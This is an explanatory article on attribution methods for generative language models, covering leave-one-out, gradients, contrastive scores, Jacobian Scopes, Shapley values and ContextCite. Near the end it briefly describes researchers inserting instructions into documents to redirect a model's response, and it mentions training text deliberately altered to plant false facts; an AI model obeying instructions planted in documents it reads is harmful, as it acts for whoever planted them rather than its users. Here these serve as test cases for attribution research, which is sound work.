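# Target-conditioned attribution for generative language models

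## The question attribution answers and the background it needs

Target-conditioned attribution is a family of techniques for finding out what made a language model produce a particular piece of text. The text being explained is called the target, and it can be a word, a sentence or a whole answer that the model has already produced. The techniques give a score to each source that could have contributed to the target. A source can be a word or sentence in the prompt, or a document from the model's training data. The techniques score a source only on its contribution to the target, because a sentence can matter a great deal to an answer as a whole but hardly at all to one word in it.

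Suppose an editor gives a model the text "The bridge opened in 1931. It closed for repairs in 1947," and asks for a summary. The model writes "The bridge opened in 1947," and the editor wants to know where the wrong date came from. The model may have taken the year from the second sentence, or from a training document that gives 1947 as the opening date of this bridge or another with the same name. A clearer prompt might fix the first problem, while the second would call for correcting the training data.

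Errors like this are common. In a BBC test of four AI assistants, which Nieman Lab reported in February 2025, 19% of answers introduced wrong statements, numbers or dates. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis in which one claim in nine had no support in the pages that the summaries cited. Checking a claim against a cited page is a different task from attribution, although people use the word for both. The check compares two texts and does not examine the model. A page can support a claim that the model would have made anyway, and a sentence can give rise to a claim that it does not support, as with the bridge.

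### How a language model writes a sentence

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most modern language models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are decoder-only Transformers. They work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict the next token from the ones before it, pick one, append it to the text and repeat. The tokens generated so far are called the generated prefix, and the model uses them to predict the next token just as it uses the prompt.

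Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps of a single prediction. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long vector of learned numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention block contains several heads working in parallel, and at position $i$ each head computes

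$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $a_{i,j}$ are nonnegative and add up to one. The sum stops at $j = i$. This restriction is the causal mask, and it means that no position receives anything from a later one. It also settles one matter before any attribution begins: a token that comes after the target cannot have contributed to it.

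At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one raw number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Suppose only three tokens could follow "The bridge opened in", with logits of 2 for "1947", 1 for "1931" and 0 for "1950". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log-probability of "1947" is ln 0.665 = −0.408. A log-probability is never above zero, and equals zero only if the model is certain. If the model samples its token according to these probabilities, another run would give the correct year, 1931, about one time in four. Attribution explains why "1947" has a probability of 0.665, but not why a particular random draw selects it.

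Log-probabilities are convenient because they add up. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\log P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix at step $t$. If the model gave "opened" a probability of 0.5, "in" 0.9 and "1947" 0.665, the three terms are −0.693, −0.105 and −0.408. They sum to −1.206, the logarithm of the product of the three probabilities. Nobody has to generate the text again to get these numbers. When the complete text is already there, one pass through the model returns every term at once, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. So it is practical to alter the prompt, keep the target as it was, and see how far its score moves.

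### One score per source, for one target

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define an attribution method as a function of a model $p_{\text{LM}}$, an input $X$, a list of sources $S$ within that input, and a generated sequence $Y$. It returns one real number per source:

$$\tau(p_{\text{LM}}, X, S, Y) \in \mathbb{R}^{|S|}.$$

A function that returned random numbers would satisfy this definition, so we also need to specify what the numbers should measure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that a source influences the output if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates.

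Their sources are parts of the input, but the same form also covers other kinds of source. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that three research communities have been computing the same kind of function, one over input features, one over training examples, and one over internal components such as neurons. Scores for input features and training examples show what text a behaviour came from, which is what the editor is asking, while scores for components show where in the network it arises.

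The bridge example shows why $Y$ must be an argument. The sources are the two sentences of the prompt, and each sentence's score is the target's log-probability with the full prompt minus the target's log-probability without that sentence. The probabilities here are made up. With the full prompt, "opened" has probability 0.50 and "1947" has 0.665. Without the first sentence, these become 0.10 and 0.80. Without the second, they become 0.55 and 0.02.

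| Source | Score for "opened" | Score for "1947" |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | 1.61 | −0.18 |
| "It closed for repairs in 1947." | −0.10 | 3.50 |

The words "opened" and "1947" are separated only by "in" in the summary, but their explanations are nearly opposite. The first sentence accounts for "opened", but its score for "1947" is negative because it supplies the competing year, and removing it makes the error more likely. Adding the scores for both words gives the two sentences totals of 1.42 and 3.41, which wrongly suggests that both helped to produce the false date. Even one word can be too coarse a target. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows that, after "Can you stop the dog from", why a model wrote "barking" rather than "crying" is a different question from why it wrote "barking" rather than "walking".

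### Two counterfactuals

Input attribution and training data attribution both ask what would have happened without the source, but they remove it from different places.

For input attribution, the counterfactual is that a given piece of text was not in the model's input, while the model's weights stay the same. Testing this counterfactual for one sentence takes one more pass through the model.

In training data attribution, the counterfactual is a model trained without certain examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a model trained without the identified examples will no longer show the behaviour. The weights themselves would differ, so the direct test is to retrain the model. *STRIDE* (2026) calls actual retraining the most rigorous answer but says that retraining large models repeatedly is computationally prohibitive.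 Most methods therefore estimate the effect, usually with influence functions.

Researchers do retrain at a smaller scale. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes training text with "Italy" changed to "Canada", so that a cheese called Caciocavallo appears to come from Canada. The model gave fewer of the false answers after it was retrained without the ten highest-ranked training examples for each altered entity. Input attribution could not have found the cause, because the prompt, "Caciocavallo was created in the country of", does not mention Canada, and the scores can only fall on words like "Caciocavallo" and "country". Even if those scores are correct, they don't help someone trying to repair the data.

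The two kinds of attribution can both be fully true of the same output. The model may have copied "1947" from the second sentence of the prompt, and it may also have learned from thousands of training documents to favour the most recent year it has read. A low score for a single document does not mean that the document had no influence. Yu and colleagues give the example of Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw, a fact that dozens of differently worded articles may state. The model learned the fact from these articles together, but removing any one of them would probably change nothing.

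### Ablation, gradients and KL divergence

In ablation, the removal used in the bridge example, the analyst deletes a source or replaces it with something neutral, then measures the change in the target's score. This is the most direct way to test the input counterfactual, but it takes computing time, and the altered text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Some of the change in score may then come from the oddness of the text rather than the loss of the source. Ferrando and colleagues list this among ablation's limitations.

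A gradient measures sensitivity without removing anything. It consists of the derivatives of the target's score with respect to the numbers in each source's embedding, so it gives the rate at which the score would change if those numbers moved very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every input token. However, this rate can be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, point to functions such as $f(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, which are almost flat over part of their range. At $z = -6$ the slope is about 0.0025, so a straight-line forecast for a move to $z = 2$ predicts a rise of 0.02, but the actual rise is 2.12. A source on such a flat stretch gets an attribution score near zero even though removing it could change the target's score a lot.

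KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. In attribution, $P$ is typically the model's prediction with the full input and $Q$ its prediction after ablation. Suppose that removing the repairs sentence changes the probabilities of "1947", "1931" and "1950" from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.02, 0.85 and 0.13. The divergence is 1.99. If removing the opening sentence instead changes them to 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.22, which is still positive even though that sentence had been lowering the probability of the false date, "1947". KL divergence measures how much the prediction changes at the target's position, but not whether the target becomes more or less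 likely.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A set of scores can be judged on plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the standard definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020): plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They warn that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

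Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a method's highlights with those made by human annotators, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning process. Researchers usually test it by changing the sources that score highly and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the scores predict. The result is a matter of degree, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg. The same paper describes a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues. If an explanation stays the same when the model's weights are replaced with random ones, it cannot have been explaining the model.

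When a model answers correctly for the right reason, the two standards tend to agree. They disagree on errors, which people most want explained. An annotator asked to mark the evidence for the year the bridge opened would choose "opened in 1931". Given the numbers above, a faithful account of the false date gives the most weight to the repairs sentence, and a benchmark built from the annotator's marks would count that as a mistake.

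### From one label to a prediction at every step

Many attribution methods were first developed for classifiers. A classifier labels a film review "positive" or "negative", and one score per input word explains that single output. Pramanik and colleagues write that encoder models, the usual choice for such tasks, need a single attribution map, while decoder-only models need one at each token position.

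In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe that each generation step is a classification with the vocabulary as the set of labels, so any attribution method for classifiers can explain any single token. But explaining a whole response produces many more scores. In a 100-token summary of a 1,000-token document, the first summary token has 1,000 possible sources and the last has 1,099, for a total of 104,950 scores. The labels are also less distinct than "positive" and "negative", since several tokens with similar meanings may split the probability at any step.

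A larger problem than size is that each generated token is an output when the model writes it and an input from then on. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that a source can therefore affect a later token either directly or through the tokens in between. In the bridge example, the first sentence scored −0.18 for "1947", but that calculation kept the summary's earlier words fixed, including "opened". The first sentence is the main reason "opened" is there, and "1947" would have been correct after "closed for repairs in". Whether the first sentence contributed to the error depends on whether "the output" means the token "1947" given the words before it, or the whole false statement. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that the scores have no fixed meaning until someone makes that choice.

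## Specifying the target

Nguyen breaks down a request to explain a model's output into five choices, which together make up an Attribution Contract:

- The score is the number that the method explains, such as the target's logit or log-probability.
- The conditioning is whatever the analyst holds fixed.
- The output is the token, span or answer under examination.
- The process is the way the model generates text. Most models write one token after another, while a diffusion language model refines a whole text over several rounds.
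- The eligible features are the sources that can receive credit.

A token that is held fixed stays in the model's input and still affects the prediction, but the method never varies it, so it cannot receive a score.

Nguyen's main example is a translation. The prompt is 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' and the model writes "Le chien est noir." Three contracts apply:

| Setting | Score | Held fixed | Eligible sources |
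|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log-probability of "noir", given the prompt and "Le chien est" | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | the same | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Span-level | log-probability of "Le chien est noir", given the prompt | the French sentence | prompt |

In the local next-token setting, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which is reasonable because those words limit what can come next. In the prompt-conditioned setting, the credit moves to "black", the word that "noir" translates. The span-level score sums the log-probabilities of all the French tokens, so "dog" gets credit for "chien", "French" gets credit for the choice of language, and "black" is just one of several contributors.

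Adding up the terms can hide effects, as with "opened" and "1947" in the bridge example. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer living in Palm Coast, Florida, that ended just before a list of his interests. They scored parts of the prompt against the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The city scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so the total alone would suggest that the city hardly mattered.

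### The self-attribution fallacy

In the bridge example, the editor wants to know which part of the prompt supplied the date when the model wrote "1947" after "The bridge opened in". A local next-token map shows only which tokens helped to predict the next one. It could well give most of the credit to "opened in", because a year is likely to follow those words. Nguyen uses the term self-attribution fallacy for the mistake of concluding from such a map that the model invented the date from its own previous words and that the prompt played no part. This mistake could lead the editor to change how the model generates text when a sentence in the prompt needs correcting.

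To see how large the error could be, Nguyen had the model OLMoE-1B-7B answer 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. In the local setting, the generated prefix received 29% of the total attribution (ignoring plus and minus signs), the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the text, which tends to receive attribution despite carrying no content. The prefix's share is large enough for a misreading to matter, but Nguyen did not study how often people misread such maps.

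Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and computed the scores again. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and on average the two top-five lists shared just over half their tokens. The order changed because Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which moves all the eligible sources together from a blank baseline to their real values and adds up the gradients along the way. Simply hiding the prefix's scores would have left the order unchanged.

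A toy case shows the effect. Let $b$ stand for "black", $g$ for the generated prefix and $w$ for "French". Each goes from 0 (blank) to 1 (present), and the target's score is

$$f = 3bg + 2w.$$

If all three move together, "black" and the prefix split the credit for their joint term and get 1.5 each, while "French" gets 2. If the prefix stays at 1 throughout, "black" gets the full 3 and overtakes "French". A method that removes one source at a time would not show this reversal, because removing "black" lowers the score by 3 whether or not the prefix is eligible.

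### Logit, log-probability or probability

A higher logit, log-probability or probability all seem to mean that the model favours the token more, so the choice among them looks harmless. It still changes the ranking of the inputs. By the definition of softmax, $\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, where $z_t$ is the target's logit. Differentiating with respect to an input token's embedding gives

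$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t \, \nabla \log p_t.$$

The logit's gradient describes the target alone. The log-probability's gradient subtracts the average effect on all tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

In the bridge example, the probabilities are 0.665 for "1947", 0.245 for "1931" and 0.090 for "1950". Suppose the prompt word "in" raises the logits of all three years at a rate of 3, and the prompt word "1947" raises only the logit of "1947", at a rate of 2.

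| Prompt token | Logit | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "1947" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

With the logit as the target, "in" ranks first, although it doesn't favour one year over another. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. Two models can therefore make identical predictions and still have very different logit gradients. For this reason they generally prefer probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the model is nearly certain. Other methods start from the logit by design. Layer-wise relevance propagation, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes it, works backwards through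 the network and splits one token's logit into contributions that add up to it.

Nguyen measured the effect on the same 120 questions:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation of prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 |

The 0.47 is surprising because, at any single point, the gradients of the log-probability and the probability differ only by the factor $p_t$. This factor is the same for every input token, so both gradients give the same ranking of the inputs. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points, and $p_t$ changes from one point to the next, so the two total rankings can differ.

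Suppose the path has just two points, where $p_t$ is 0.05 and then 0.665. Source A has log-probability gradients of 4 and 1 at these points, and source B has 1 and 2. The averages are 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B. If each gradient is multiplied by $p_t$ before averaging, they become 0.43 for A and 0.69 for B. The probability score gives little weight to the early part of the path, where A had most of its effect. Lerma and Lucas saw the same pattern in an image classifier, where replacing probability with log-probability made a barely visible difference to two single-point methods but changed the result of a method that follows a path.

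Other evidence suggests that the choice between explaining logits and explaining probabilities should matter less for language models. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the gap between the two shrinks as the number of classes grows, and a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, each of which is a class. Nguyen's correlations don't fit that trend, possibly because the subtracted average depends mainly on the few tokens that are likely at a given step, however large the vocabulary.

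Nguyen's correlations may also overstate the effect. OLMoE sends each token through a changing selection of expert blocks, and on this model Integrated Gradients often fails to account for the full change in score, so some of the disagreement could be numerical error. The evidence is also narrow. Every result in the paper uses Integrated Gradients, the answers are short, and the experiments rely mainly on two models. The shares and correlations given here come only from OLMoE. Longer answers have longer prefixes, so the 29% would probably be higher for an essay or a report.

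### Why this token and not that one

The log-probability already contains a comparison. Rearranging its gradient gives

$$\nabla \log p_t = (1 - p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t} \nabla z_s\Big],$$

which sets the target against a weighted average of all its rivals. For "1947", the weights are 0.73 on "1931" and 0.27 on "1950". Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested this idea on image classifiers. When they altered images along the gradient of a class's logit, the logit went up, but the class's probability and the model's accuracy did not follow it. Altering the images along the weighted contrast raised both.

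An analyst can also pick one rival. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) takes the general form of the question from earlier work on how people explain things: "why P, rather than Q?" Q is called the foil. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* applies the idea to next-token prediction by replacing the target's score $q(y_t \mid x)$ with its lead over a foil, $q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)$. Gradient methods then differentiate this lead. The erasure version measures how much of the lead disappears when token $x_i$ does:

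$$S(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big] - \big[q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i}) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big].$$

Logits and log-probabilities give the same answer here, because the normalising term is the same for both tokens and cancels. Applying the formula to whole sentences, with the made-up probabilities of the bridge example, gives these scores:

| Source | "1947" | "1947" rather than "1931" | "1947" rather than "1950" |
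|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | −0.18 | −1.77 | 0.33 |
| "It closed for repairs in 1947." | 3.50 | 4.75 | 3.87 |

The opening sentence looks almost irrelevant to "1947" when that date is scored alone. Its score is strongly negative when "1947" is compared with "1931", and slightly positive when it is compared with "1950". All three scores are correct, but an editor who wants to know why the model produced "1947" instead of the true date, "1931", would need the score from that comparison.

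Contrasting the target with a foil also removes evidence that both tokens share. After "Can you stop the dog from", ordinary gradient scores for "barking" tend to favour "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing" but fits "crying" and "walking" equally well. Contrastive scores favour "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

Yin and Neubig tested their scores on pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the grammatical choice, as "teenagers" does in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". Contrastive scores generally ranked the known word higher than ordinary scores did, especially when it was far from the target. However, grammar rules decided what counted as evidence, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. In a second test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without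 an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. The improvement is small, and the task suited contrastive scores because the students had to choose between two words.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found that contrastive scores had almost no advantage over ordinary ones in text classification. With two possible labels, the two kinds of score correlated above 0.99. With five medical occupations, both agreed about equally well with the words people had highlighted. This is compatible with contrast helping in language models. Labels such as "nurse" and "physician" are the same kind of answer, so they share little evidence that a contrast could remove, whereas a language model must choose a word with the right grammar, number and meaning.

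Finding a suitable foil is often the hard part. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. The target was the first token at which the answer went wrong, and the foil was the highest-ranked alternative that put the answer back on course when substituted. They also required the wrong token's logit to lead by more than 1. They found such a pair for only about a fifth of the failures overall, with rates ranging from 17% to 41% across the benchmarks.

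When a wrong token could be paired with an acceptable one, the explanation could be clear. A 0.6-billion-parameter model told not to use commas wrote one where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in that model, but it did in a 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues found no explanation for many of the mathematics failures, even after tracing the scores through the network's layers. Wrong answers that build up over several steps may have no single token to explain.

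### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, treat the choice of score as a choice of direction. Let $y$ be the model's final vector, which the unembedding matrix $W$ turns into logits $z = Wy$. The Jacobian $J_i = \partial y / \partial x_i$ describes how small changes in input token $i$ move $y$. For any direction $v$, the token's influence is

$$\lVert v^\top J_i \rVert_2,$$

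the largest movement along $v$ that a small change of fixed size in the token's embedding can cause. One backward pass gives this number for every input token. Liu and colleagues use three directions.

Semantic Scope takes $v$ to be the target's row of $W$, so it explains the target's logit. Liu and colleagues introduce it as tracing the target's predicted probability, but their formula differentiates the logit, and as the "in" example showed, the two can give different results.

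Fisher Scope explains the whole predicted distribution. The obvious approach would be to take the gradient of the KL divergence between the original prediction and the altered one, but that divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead, which depends on the Fisher information matrix

$$F = W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W.$$

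They take $v$ to be the leading eigenvector of $F$, the direction in which a small movement of $y$ changes the prediction most. In a simplified version of the bridge example, with one coordinate of $y$ for each of the three years, this direction raises "1947" by 1 while lowering "1931" by 0.86 and "1950" by 0.14. This is close to the contrast between the two leading candidates, even though nobody specified them.

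Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. It takes $v$ to be the direction of $y$, so it measures changes in the length of $y$. Lengthening $y$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor. For example, doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "1947" from 0.665 to 0.867 without changing the order of the years. Liu and colleagues recommend this score mainly for numerical data, where it shows which earlier values narrow or widen a forecast.

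Fisher and Temperature Scopes take no target, yet they did well on a task that has one. Liu and colleagues blanked out the top-ranked input tokens and measured the fall in the correct next token's log-probability, for six models on two datasets. Fisher Scope beat Semantic Scope in all twelve combinations, by 0.01 to 0.14 on scores of roughly 0.8 to 1.8. Their explanation is that the tokens that move the whole prediction are also the ones its likely outcomes depend on. The simplified bridge example is consistent with this, at least when the target is one of the model's leading candidates. Fisher Scope is less suitable for studying errors, because it gives the same map whether the question is about "1947" or "1931". None of the three scores has a sign, so they cannot distinguish a sentence that made the wrong date more likely from one that made it less likely.

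### Scoring a whole answer

For longer outputs, one must also choose whether to re-score the original text or generate a new one. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) re-scores the original response. It removes sentences from the documents supplied with a question, leaves the question unchanged, and computes the response's log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the response. For a long response $p$ is tiny, so the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability. To explain one statement within the response, *ContextCite* scores only that statement's tokens and holds the earlier part of the response fixed.

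Re-scoring requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, therefore also have the model generate a new answer to the altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original. The score then reflects how much the answer changes rather than how probable the original answer remains. If removing a sentence from the prompt leads the model to write "The bridge began service in 1947", the original wording may have become much less likely even though the meaning is the same. In their experiments, some similarity measures gave explanations close to those based on log-probability, depending on the model and the task.

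A software library can support several contracts. Nguyen places Captum and Inseq under the local next-token setting, but their documentation covers broader uses. Captum can explain the summed log-probability of a whole string using only parts of the prompt, which is a span-level question. Inseq lets users choose probability, entropy or a contrastive difference as the score (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023). For models with a separate encoder, users can also include or exclude the generated prefix. Readers therefore can't tell from a library's name alone which question a published map addresses.

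| Method | Paper | What it scores | Eligible sources | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive gradients and erasure | Yin and Neubig | one token's lead over a foil | input tokens | Why this token and not that one? |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* | one token's logit | input tokens, including the prefix | How does this logit divide among the earlier tokens? |
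| Semantic Scope | Liu and colleagues | one token's logit | input tokens, including the prefix | Which tokens is this logit most sensitive to? |
| Fisher Scope | Liu and colleagues | the whole distribution | input tokens, including the prefix | Which tokens could change the prediction most? |
| Temperature Scope | Liu and colleagues | confidence | input tokens, including the prefix | Which tokens make the model more or less certain? |
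| HETA | Pramanik and colleagues | the prediction at one target token | input tokens, including the prefix | Which earlier tokens led to this one? |
| CAGE | Walker and Ewetz | chosen output sentences | prompt and earlier output | What influenced this answer, directly or through earlier output? |
| ContextCite | Cohen-Wang and colleagues | log-odds of a response or statement | sentences in the supplied documents | Which sentences made the model say this? |
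| MExGen | Monteiro Paes and colleagues | average log-probability, or similarity to a new answer | sentences, phrases or words of the input | Which parts keep the answer likely, or keep it the same? |
| Captum | Miglani and colleagues | summed log-probability of a chosen string | chosen parts of the prompt | Which parts of the prompt made this string likely? |
| Inseq | Sarti and colleagues | chosen by the user | input tokens, with or without the prefix in some models | Depends on the settings |

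## Attribution by removing parts of the input

The scores for "opened" and "1947" in the bridge example came from deleting one sentence at a time and recording how far the target's log-probability fell. Researchers call this method leave-one-out. For a response $R$ to a question $Q$ with a context $C$, source $s_i$ gets the score

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

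A score of 0.69 means that deleting the source halves the probability of the response. The method takes one pass through the model for the full context and one more for each source, so an article of 98 sentences takes 99 passes.

### Redundant sources

Leave-one-out fails when two sources carry the same information. Suppose that two sentences in a prompt both state the answer to a question. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 when the prompt contains either sentence or both, and 0.1 when it contains neither. Deleting one sentence leaves the probability at 0.9, so each sentence scores 0 (in probabilities, to keep the arithmetic simple). Judged by these scores, neither sentence mattered, although deleting both would lower the probability by 0.8.

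The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids this by testing each source in the company of every possible subset of the others. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, use a definition that, for a source $z$ among $N$ sources, is equivalent to

$$\phi_z = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S + z) - v(S)\big].$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of sources that leaves out $z$, including the empty set, and $S + z$ is the same set with $z$ added. The value $v(S)$ is the target's score when only the sources in $S$ are present. The formula averages the effect of adding $z$ over all subsets of a given size, and then averages over the sizes. In the example, adding either sentence to an empty prompt raises the probability by 0.8, and adding it to a prompt that already contains the other raises the probability by 0, so each sentence's Shapley value is 0.4. Shapley values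 always add up to the difference between the target's score with all the sources and its score with none, which is 0.8 here.

A linear fit gives the same result. The analyst removes random subsets of the sources, records the probability each time, and finds the weights that best predict it. If all four subsets of the two sentences are sampled equally often, a sentence's weight is the average probability with it minus the average without it, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

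Neither alternative is better than leave-one-out in every respect. Compare the case in which the answer needs both sentences, such as a question that combines two facts:

| Case | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley or linear score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both sentences are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

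An editor who wants to stop the model from giving this answer must delete both sentences in the first case but only one in the second. Only the leave-one-out scores show this difference, because the Shapley and linear scores are the same in both cases.

Shapley values and linear weights also differ when there are more than two copies. If ten sentences all state the answer, each has a Shapley value of 0.8/10 = 0.08. The linear weight of each is only 0.8/512, or about 0.0016, because a sentence changes the probability only in subsets that contain none of the other nine, and only 1 in 512 subsets does. Exact Shapley values, however, require too much computation for long inputs, since an article of 98 sentences has about $3 \times 10^{29}$ subsets.

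### ContextCite

ContextCite uses the linear fit, with changes that make it work on a few dozen subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the scores as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps or deletes each sentence with probability one half.
3. Compute the probability of the original response given the remaining sentences, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 to 256 times.
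5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the masks, using a form of regression called Lasso.
6. Use the fitted weight of each sentence as its score.

Step 3 uses log-odds because a linear fit to raw probabilities can predict values below 0 or above 1. When either sentence is enough, such a fit predicts 0.3 with neither sentence, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both. A fit to the log-odds gives each sentence a weight of 2.20, and its predictions convert to probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96. These are all valid probabilities, but they still differ noticeably from the true values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 because no linear model can represent "either is enough".

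Lasso lets ContextCite estimate its weights from a small number of ablations. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses 32 ablations. Ordinary regression would have to estimate 98 weights and an intercept from 32 measurements, so many different sets of weights would fit equally well. Lasso adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This works well if the response depends on only a few sentences. In that case, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $d$ is the total number of sentences. Doubling $k$ doubles the number of ablations needed, and increasing $d$ from 100 to 200 raises it by about 15%.

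Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption by deleting sentences one at a time and counting how many deletions changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The counts were usually small, even for long contexts. However, this leave-one-out test would miss a sentence whose content appears elsewhere in the context, so the model may draw on more sentences than they counted.

The ContextCite paper compares its method with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, using two models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in log-probability. The other checked whether the scores could predict the effect of new random deletions. ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat the alternatives overall. That is a good result for so few ablations, because the Wikipedia articles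 in one dataset average 166 sentences, and leave-one-out needs a pass for each sentence. The comparison somewhat favours ContextCite, since the second test uses the same kind of random deletion that its linear model is fitted to.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried Kernel SHAP, which also fits a linear model but weights the masks so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. ContextCite found more influential sentences, especially with few ablations.

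In a more demanding test, researchers planted a known cause to see whether the method would find it. They inserted instructions into documents to change the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the inserted text first more than 95% of the time, though some of the test sets had only about twenty examples each. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the inserted text. The model also refused without the insertion, so the sentence about the protester was the real cause of the refusal.

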